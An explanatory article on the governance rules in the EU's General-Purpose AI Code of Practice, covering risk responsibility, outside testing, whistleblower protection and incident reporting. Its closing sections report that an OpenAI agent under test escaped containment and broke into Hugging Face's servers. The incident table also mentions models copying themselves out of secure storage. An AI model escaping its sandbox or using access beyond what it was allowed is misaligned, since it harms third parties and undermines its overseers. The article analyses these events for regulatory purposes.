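# Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel and the company governance rules in the EU's code for general-purpose AI

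## The EU's code for advanced AI models and the experts who drafted its governance rules

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build AI models, such as large language models, that can perform many different tasks and be used in many different products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the European Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover every provider, the EU's term for a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third, on safety and security, covers only the few providers of the most advanced models. It includes governance rules on who inside the company is responsible for risk, who checks from outside, how staff can raise concerns, and when the company must tell the authorities that something has gone wrong. A group led by Marietje Schaake,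 a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, drafted these rules, with the AI governance researchers Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs.

The code is based on a binding law, the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Under Article 55 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and intrusion. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The code's safety chapter lists four systemic risks that every company using the chapter must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of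 human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers.

The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to a joint statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, hosts with the final text (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). In July 2025, Soder and Prović put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a brief for the think tank interface. One company can own several of those models, so the number of providers was closer to the drafters' assumption than 33. But the drafters expected hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years, though the Commission can change it.

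### What a signature is worth

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. European standards bodies normally turn broad legal duties into technical detail, but Soder and Prović point out that this can take years. A code was quicker, which mattered because the duties for general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025.

A provider that signs the code (a signatory) may use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, then focuses on whether the signatory keeps its commitments. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The AI Office promised that, in the early period, it would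 treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith and would not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments.

The code does not create a presumption of conformity, however. Under that presumption, the authorities start by assuming that a company obeys the law because it follows an official harmonised standard. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already warned that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, the Commission could accept that a signatory had kept every commitment and still find a breach of Article 55. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Article 55 either.

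Signatories may withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version.

### Schaake, Anderljung and Reuel

The AI Office chose the thirteen experts for their expertise and independence, and paid none of them for the role.

Schaake sat in the European Parliament for the Dutch liberal party D66 from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on trade, digital freedoms and stricter export controls for surveillance technology. When the AI Office appointed her, she held posts at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centered AI and had just published *The Tech Coup* (2024), a book on the political power of technology companies. She now writes columns for the *Financial Times* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, and in 2026 she published a Dutch book on AI and democracy, *De Machtscode*.

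Anderljung was director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that began in Oxford. He had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office and was lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards and reporting duties for the most capable models. Of the three, he had worked most directly on the kind of rule the group had to write.

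Reuel was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Her field is technical AI governance, which includes the methods outsiders need to test a model or check a developer's claims about it.

People outside the drafting group cannot tell which expert wrote which part of the governance rules. The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), lists nine names on its cover, and all the experts signed a confidentiality declaration that binds them until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them from it in writing.

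### From the first draft to the final text

The AI Office opened the process with a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions, and an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The nearly 1,000 attendees were model providers, other businesses, academics, civil society groups and independent experts, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Four working groups divided the work. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 covered the assessment of systemic risk, and Working Group 3 covered technical safeguards. Schaake's Working Group 4 covered what the first draft called "governance risk mitigation".

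The first draft of the code came out on 14 November 2024, at 36 pages, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second followed on 19 December, with 66 pages and a new layer of performance indicators. In March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combined the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 into a single Safety and Security section with sixteen commitments. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, just over two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May, and had reduced the sixteen commitments to ten.

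In the final text, each commitment states a duty, and the measures under it set out how to meet it. The two main documents are the Safety and Security Framework ("Framework"), which describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk in general, and the Model Report, which does the same for a particular model. Working Group 4's part of the first draft had eight measures, whose subjects are now spread across the final text.

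| First draft, November 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| 15. Responsibility for systemic risk among executives and on the board | Commitment 8 |
| 16. Yearly check of the Framework and of adherence to it | Measure 1.3 |
| 17. Assessment by independent experts | Appendix 3.5 (before release) and Measure 3.5 (after release) |
| 18. Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 |
| 19. Whistleblowing protections | Measure 8.3, among the signs of a healthy risk culture |
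| 20. Notifications to the AI Office | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |
| 21. Documentation | Measure 10.1 |
| 22. Public transparency | Measure 10.2 |

The final glossary lists Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as governance mitigations, which cover slightly different topics from those Working Group 4 started with. They include the Framework and the Model Report, which were outside the governance part of the first draft, but not independent testing, which is now part of risk analysis.

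Some rules became more detailed during drafting. The first draft covered responsibility inside the company in two sentences, one for executives and one for the board. The final version is detailed enough that the European Commission has since published a legal analysis of how to read it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The drafters also added fixed deadlines for incident reporting.

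The November 2024 draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and model reports, except for passages that would substantially raise systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The final Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of the company approving it, and the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

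### Complaints about the process

Civil society groups complained most loudly about access. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while everyone else met the chairs mainly in plenary sessions where few people could speak. In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged influence over the text.

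The Commission gave its reasons in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), before the first of these workshops on 23 October 2024. It argued that the code addresses providers and that all participants would receive minutes. Article 56 gives the first argument some support, since it invites providers to take part in drawing up a code and other groups only to support the process. The chairs could also meet anyone who asked. But the minutes were a weak safeguard because they were "high-level" and the workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. An outsider therefore could not trace a change in the text to the company that wanted it.

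Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three members of the European Parliament also questioned the timing of the appointments and the experts' international expertise. When the final text appeared, the Parliament's lead members on the Act spoke of intense lobbying but called the result a compromise that kept the core protections.

Industry objected mainly to the code's substance. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. This is a serious argument against Working Group 4's rules, because the Act supports some of them more clearly than others. Article 55 explicitly requires incident reporting but does not mention board committees or outside evaluators. For those, the first draft relied on the general duty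 to assess and mitigate systemic risk, together with a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act.

The drafters had defended the chapter in a joint statement on the day it came out, before Meta's announcement. They mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. But that assessment concerns whether a code covers the Act's obligations, not whether it goes beyond them, so it did not really address Meta's objection.

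Neither side could have blocked the text during drafting. Unlike European standards bodies, which work by consensus, the experts could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. In practice, the experts' independence was limited, because the code would have been of little use if no major provider signed it or if the Commission did not endorse it.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Six are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Two others are Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. The other thirteen are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Cohere, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it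 meets the duties on transparency and copyright. In April the Commission listed 28 companies besides xAI. Eight have since left the list and one has joined, but none of the large American developers has left. Meta is still not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The Commission could once put pressure on companies that stayed out of the code, because the original Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allowed it to give a code "general validity" across the Union. On one reading, companies could then no longer choose another route to compliance. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, removed this power. According to the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026), codes do not need that kind of approval because they have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. Meta therefore keeps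 its right to demonstrate compliance in its own way.

The Omnibus did not change the duties of model providers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in the Act's list of sensitive uses, to December 2027 and August 2028. Some press coverage described this as a delay of the whole Act, a description the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls misleading. The guide confirms that the obligations for general-purpose models still apply.

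Those obligations had applied for a year with no means of enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

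The evaluation unit had only 36 people when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office still sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

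## Who answers for risk inside a company, and who checks from outside

Under Commitment 8 of the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must decide who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and give those people the resources they need. It must also describe in its Framework how it divides this responsibility.

The chapter calls a company's top leadership its management body. This body's executive function is to run the company, and its supervisory function is to oversee the people who run it. In many companies, a board of directors does the supervising. Measure 8.1 divides the work on systemic risk into four responsibilities.

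| Responsibility | The work | Who may hold it | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and the managers under them | None |
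| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | At least one executive |
| Assurance | Giving the board evidence that the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | The board, through periodic reviews |

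The heads of research and product own the risk because they make the decisions that create it, such as what to train and when to release it. They also have launch dates to meet, which gives them a reason to play the risk down, so a different executive has to monitor them. But this executive usually answers to the same chief executive, so the assurance role gives the board a source of information outside the executive team.

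Measure 8.1 requires clear responsibilities that suit the company's structure, but not this exact arrangement. A company that adopts everything in the table, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research or product appears only in the conditions for that presumption. The version for small firms omits it, so a start-up's head of research could arguably also do the monitoring.

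Measure 8.2 covers resources: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power matters because thorough tests of a large model need a lot of computing time, which the company's researchers also want. Commitment 8 gives none of the four role-holders a veto over a release.

### An invented company

Suppose a company called Tarnwood employs 1,500 people and sells a model that writes software. One of its systemic risks is that the model could help with large-scale cyberattacks. The board's risk committee oversees this risk. The head of product owns it and has passed day-to-day responsibility to the manager of the coding product. A chief risk officer, who has a separate team and no launch targets, runs the risk assessment. The head of internal audit checks whether the product and risk teams followed the Framework and reports to the risk committee.

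Suppose a company's chief risk officer resigns two months before a release, and the chief executive gives the job to the head of research, who understands the model better than anyone else. Someone still holds each of the four responsibilities. But if the cyber tests give an unclear result, the same person now has to decide whether to test for another month and explain any delay.

Tarnwood has lost the presumption, though it has not necessarily broken Measure 8.1. It could try to persuade the AI Office that another safeguard serves the same purpose, such as an independent safety council that reports to the board. This would be hard, since the head of research would be checking their own work. Giving the job to the general counsel would restore the separation, but the monitoring team would then need enough technical staff to make up for what its new head does not know.

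### How the drafters arrived at four roles

The first draft called only for responsibility and resources at executive and board level, and gave a risk committee as an example. A month later, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged the two measures into one commitment and added proposed performance indicators. For larger companies, these included a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk team, and a board committee with internal auditors who report directly to it.

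Those indicators followed the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The model separates the people who run a risky business from the specialists who monitor its risks, and both from the auditors who check on them. Companies in other industries already use it, so the drafters did not have to invent a structure for AI.

Some participants found this too prescriptive, partly because they read the indicators as compulsory. The drafters replied in the third draft that they had not meant them to be. They dropped performance indicators from the whole code and instead stated a goal and some ways for a company to show it had reached it. The four responsibilities and the presumption both date from this draft. At that stage a company could also earn the presumption by following the three lines model itself, either of two international risk management standards, or a framework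 from the US standards agency NIST.

The final text removed those alternatives, so the arrangement in the table is now the only listed route to the presumption. The final text is looser in other respects. The third draft made the internal auditors organisationally independent of the executives and held them to industry best practice, whereas the final text requires only that internal assurance be "appropriate". The glossary defines that word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives the AI Office some basis for judging compliance. But an auditor whose budget depends on the executives is in a weak position to criticise them, a problem the earlier wording addressed directly.

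### OpenAI's arrangements

Signatories can fill these roles in different ways, and outsiders often cannot tell who holds them. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise its full board on critical safety decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Such a committee fits the oversight role, but it is less clear who fills the monitoring role. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

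Dissolving a team does not breach Commitment 8, because the code does not require a department. But if the executive who took over the work also runs research or product, OpenAI is in Tarnwood's position. The AI Office should be able to find out who took over, since it receives the full Framework, in which signatories must keep the description of responsibilities up to date. The public is entitled to a summary at most.

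Companies writing this part of a Framework can start from a template. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the code. The template uses the same sequence of oversight, ownership, support and assurance, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code.

### The yearly check of the Framework

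Measure 1.3 also requires a signatory to check whether its Framework still works. It must do this every 12 months from the release of a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework no longer fits its risks or that the company is not following it. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit its current models and the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each case since the last assessment in which it did not follow the Framework and explains why. If more lapses are likely, it must plan how to prevent them.

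The first draft had already required this every year. The second draft required companies to check adherence six months after releasing a model, and adequacy at least every six months. Providers complained that this would produce paperwork without a matching gain in safety, and said they would rather reassess when something important had changed. The third draft went back to 12 months and removed the separate adherence assessment. On adherence, companies then had to consider only whether there was strong reason to believe they would follow their Framework in the future. The final text brought back the review of past lapses, which was an improvement because it is harder for a company to explain away a list of its failures than to be optimistic about next year.

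The drafters also gave up the third draft's requirement that a company send each assessment to its board and to the AI Office within five business days. Measures 1.3 and 1.4 of the final text contain neither duty. The AI Office automatically receives the Framework and its updates, each with a log of what changed and why, but not the assessment behind them. Measure 1.3 does not specify who must carry out the assessment, so the team that wrote the Framework may also assess it.

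### Testing by outsiders

The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing before release. The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they asked participants who should count as a suitable evaluator. Providers answered that the field of outside evaluators was still too young for a strict rule. They also feared that, in effect, no model could be released without an outsider's approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

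The second draft limited mandatory outside assessment of a systemic risk to two situations. A company needed one if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required national security secrets.

The drafters responded in two ways to the fear that outside evaluation would become an approval regime. The evaluators' findings would go into the Model Report, which was due only when the model reached the market, and a company could reject an evaluator's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. The company would therefore still decide whether to release a model, with advice from outside experts.

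The third draft reversed the rule by making outside assessment the default for every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe model or was about as safe as one already on the market. In return, the draft gave providers a grace period until 2 November 2025 and the right to reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets.

Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter keeps outside testing as the default but drops the grace period. It allows two exceptions:

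- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known features that would make it materially more dangerous. A new flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors will therefore rarely qualify, while a smaller version of an existing model often might.
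- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It may then release the model without outside tests, but it has to treat their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company could abuse the second exception by making only a half-hearted search for an outside evaluator. The main safeguard is that the company must justify the lack of one to the AI Office in its Model Report.

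Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security. The company must give them enough computing power, time and access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and prepare the model for them.

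Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. The definition leaves unclear whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence, which matters because the company chooses the evaluator.

The groups that wanted mandatory testing got most of what they asked for on the most capable new models. But the duty in the third draft covered assessments of systemic risk as a whole, while the final one, in Appendix 3.5, covers only tests of the model. No outsider has to judge whether the company was right to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable, and that conclusion decides whether the model is released.

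Under Measure 3.5, testing can continue after release. In METR's template, the developer gives outside evaluators access to its most capable model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, and to their reasoning traces.

### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor or evaluator does. The first draft required companies to set up whistleblowing channels, protect the people who used them, and tell staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed.

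The second draft kept whistleblowing as a separate commitment and restated the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937). Companies with more than 50 employees would need confidential reporting channels. They would have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and could not punish the person who made it. The draft only encouraged smaller companies to do something similar.

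Some participants worried that paraphrasing the directive would cause confusion wherever the wording differed from the law. In the third draft, the drafters therefore moved the directive to proposed explanatory text and kept a separate, much shorter commitment. Companies of any size would promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and would remind staff of the mailbox once a year. The drafters called this a "modest" requirement.

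The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblower protection. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists seven signs of one. Two of these are telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to competent authorities. The protection now covers "any person" rather than only workers, and the examples of retaliation include dismissal, legal action and a hostile work environment. But the promise not to retaliate has become one of several signs of a healthy culture, and the AI Office could find it harder to enforce because a company might point to the others. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies, and the chapter states that Measure 8.3 does not affect it.

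### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October. The next day OpenAI replied that it had parted ways with them the week before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the three had done (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

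The researchers believe OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from what he shared. The three also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made other staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

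The two accounts differ more on the motive than on the facts. Korbak's messages to METR could be what OpenAI means by mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext without knowing what he sent.

Even if Korbak is right, the non-retaliation example in Measure 8.3 probably would not cover him. It concerns information given to competent authorities, public bodies such as the AI Office and national regulators, and METR is a private nonprofit. The example also mentions "publishing" information, which might protect people who go public, but the three published their letter only after losing their jobs.

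Two other examples in Measure 8.3 fit the case better: staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them, and staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. If OpenAI dismissed a researcher for speaking frankly to investigators it had invited in, that would count against it on both. But the code also protects confidential business information, so a signatory may discipline staff who leak it. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for survey results from before and after the dismissals, which would be better evidence of a chilling effect than either side's statement.

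METR could still qualify as an independent external evaluator, though there are doubts about how freely it could work on the Hugging Face case. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit by METR and another organisation, Redwood, and had provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. Such limits would not necessarily make METR dependent on OpenAI, because the code's definition depends on who controls the conclusions, but they would raise the question of whether METR had adequate access. For model tests under Appendix 3.5, a company must describe the evaluators' access in its Model Report or have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly. Those rules did not apply to METR's work because it was investigating an incident rather than testing a model for release.

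## Reporting serious incidents to regulators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the code gives signatories fixed deadlines. It also covers how they should look for incidents and what they must tell the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU.

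### Finding and recording incidents

A developer often cannot see the harm its model causes, because it happens in a customer's product or on someone else's computers. Measure 9.1 in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues therefore requires signatories to check outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the signatory or the authorities. Reports made directly to the authorities let the AI Office learn of incidents that the provider has missed or does not want to disclose.

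Companies also have to keep records before anything goes wrong. Otherwise the logs that would explain an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the company hears of it.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a signatory must record and report, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model played a part
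5. what material there is on the model's part in it
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

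### The deadlines

The time allowed for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49) of the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days | No |
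| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, not proof. But Commitment 9 does not specify whose knowledge counts, and an engineer may know weeks before the chief executive. It also allows a late first report in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

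The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", which means that the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of that point. The company initially decides for itself when an incident is resolved, but it gains little by delaying the decision because it must keep sending updates in the meantime. It must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

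### A worked example

Suppose Tarnwood, the invented company from the previous section, learns on 2 March 2026 that its coding model played a part in a serious breach at another firm. The breach happened in February, but the five days run from 2 March, so the first report is due by 7 March. The report must contain the first seven items on the list, from the dates of the incident to Tarnwood's recommendations to the authorities. If Tarnwood does not yet know how much data the victim lost, it still files the report and notes that this information is missing.

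If Tarnwood files on 7 March, its first update is due by 4 April. In it, Tarnwood corrects the first report and adds what it has learned so far about the remaining two items, the root cause analysis and the patterns from monitoring. On 20 April Tarnwood finishes fixing the weakness and helping the victim recover, which resolves the incident and ends the four-weekly updates. The final report, with all nine items, is due by 19 June. If the report has that date, Tarnwood must keep it until at least 19 June 2031.

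In November 2025, the European Commission published a template and guidance for reporting incidents involving models with systemic risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. These are separate from its draft guidance and template for Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, though the aims overlap. The Article 73 draft (European Commission, 2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable and lets authorities act in time.

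### From "undue delay" to fixed deadlines

Participants liked the reporting duty in the first draft, but asked what counted as a serious incident and how companies should find and report one. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cited the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. It also directed companies to concentrate on harms that are easier to identify, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. That list omitted breaches of fundamental-rights law, but the final text sets a 15-day deadline for reporting them.

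The second draft had no fixed deadlines. How quickly a company had to report depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could do something about it. These criteria are sensible, but they would have let a company defend almost any delay. The draft also required companies to keep records for only 12 months, which is short for incidents that may take months to come to light and longer to investigate.

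### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms marked "yes" in the table. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot or an agent, while the code's safety chapter covers the model inside it. Commitment 9 connects the two through a test of whether the model's involvement led to the harm.

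The code is less clear about which cybersecurity breaches signatories must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention breaches, and the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the code. The five-day deadline may therefore apply only to a breach that also causes one of the Act's harms, such as serious harm to property, although the code can also be read more broadly as a promise to report every serious breach.

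The glossary favours the narrow reading. But the drafters explicitly included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and such a theft may not hurt anyone until much later. The chapter's rules are also to be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A cautious signatory would therefore report the breach, especially since, under the chapter, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

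### Near misses

A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The first draft was inconsistent about whether companies had to report near misses, and the second "encouraged" them to do so. The final Commitment 9 dropped that encouragement and requires companies to report near misses to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident, in the last of the nine items.

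Companies must still use near misses internally to decide when to reassess their Framework, and must consider them when identifying systemic risks. A near miss can also be a reason to update a Model Report, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

There is a good case for reporting near misses as well, because they can reveal the same weaknesses as accidents before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "could have caused harm" as incidents. But Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents, and a duty to report near misses would have given Meta an easy example when it later objected that the code goes beyond the Act. The final text is a compromise that requires companies to learn from near misses, although the AI Office may never hear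 of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which is also an AI-generated summary. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did, without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

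*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had five days to report it. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so its first report would have been due by 26 July at the latest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office but gives no date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

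OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw models under test reaching the open internet. After a second alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI has conceded that some could have led to an earlier response.

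The Hugging Face breach had not happened yet, so neither warning started the reporting deadline for it. But both look like near misses, and they gave OpenAI a reason to reassess its Framework. If the code had required reports of near misses, the AI Office could have known about the escapes about six weeks before the breach.

### Unreleased models and the research exemption

OpenAI held an unreleased internal research model chiefly responsible for the break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose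 model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market.

There is a strong case that OpenAI had to report this incident even if an unreleased model did most of the damage. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, pointed out. Commitment 9 covers indirect involvement too, so that model could trigger the duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, likewise concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

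A break-in by unreleased models alone is a harder case. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the chapter defines to include development before release, so it is hard for a signatory to argue that the code does not cover its tests. But the promise cannot widen the Act's scope, and the Commission's fines are for breaches of the Act.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission probably cannot rely on that exception, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for an agent that escapes from one. A better argument for the Commission is that Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their models, not only from selling them.

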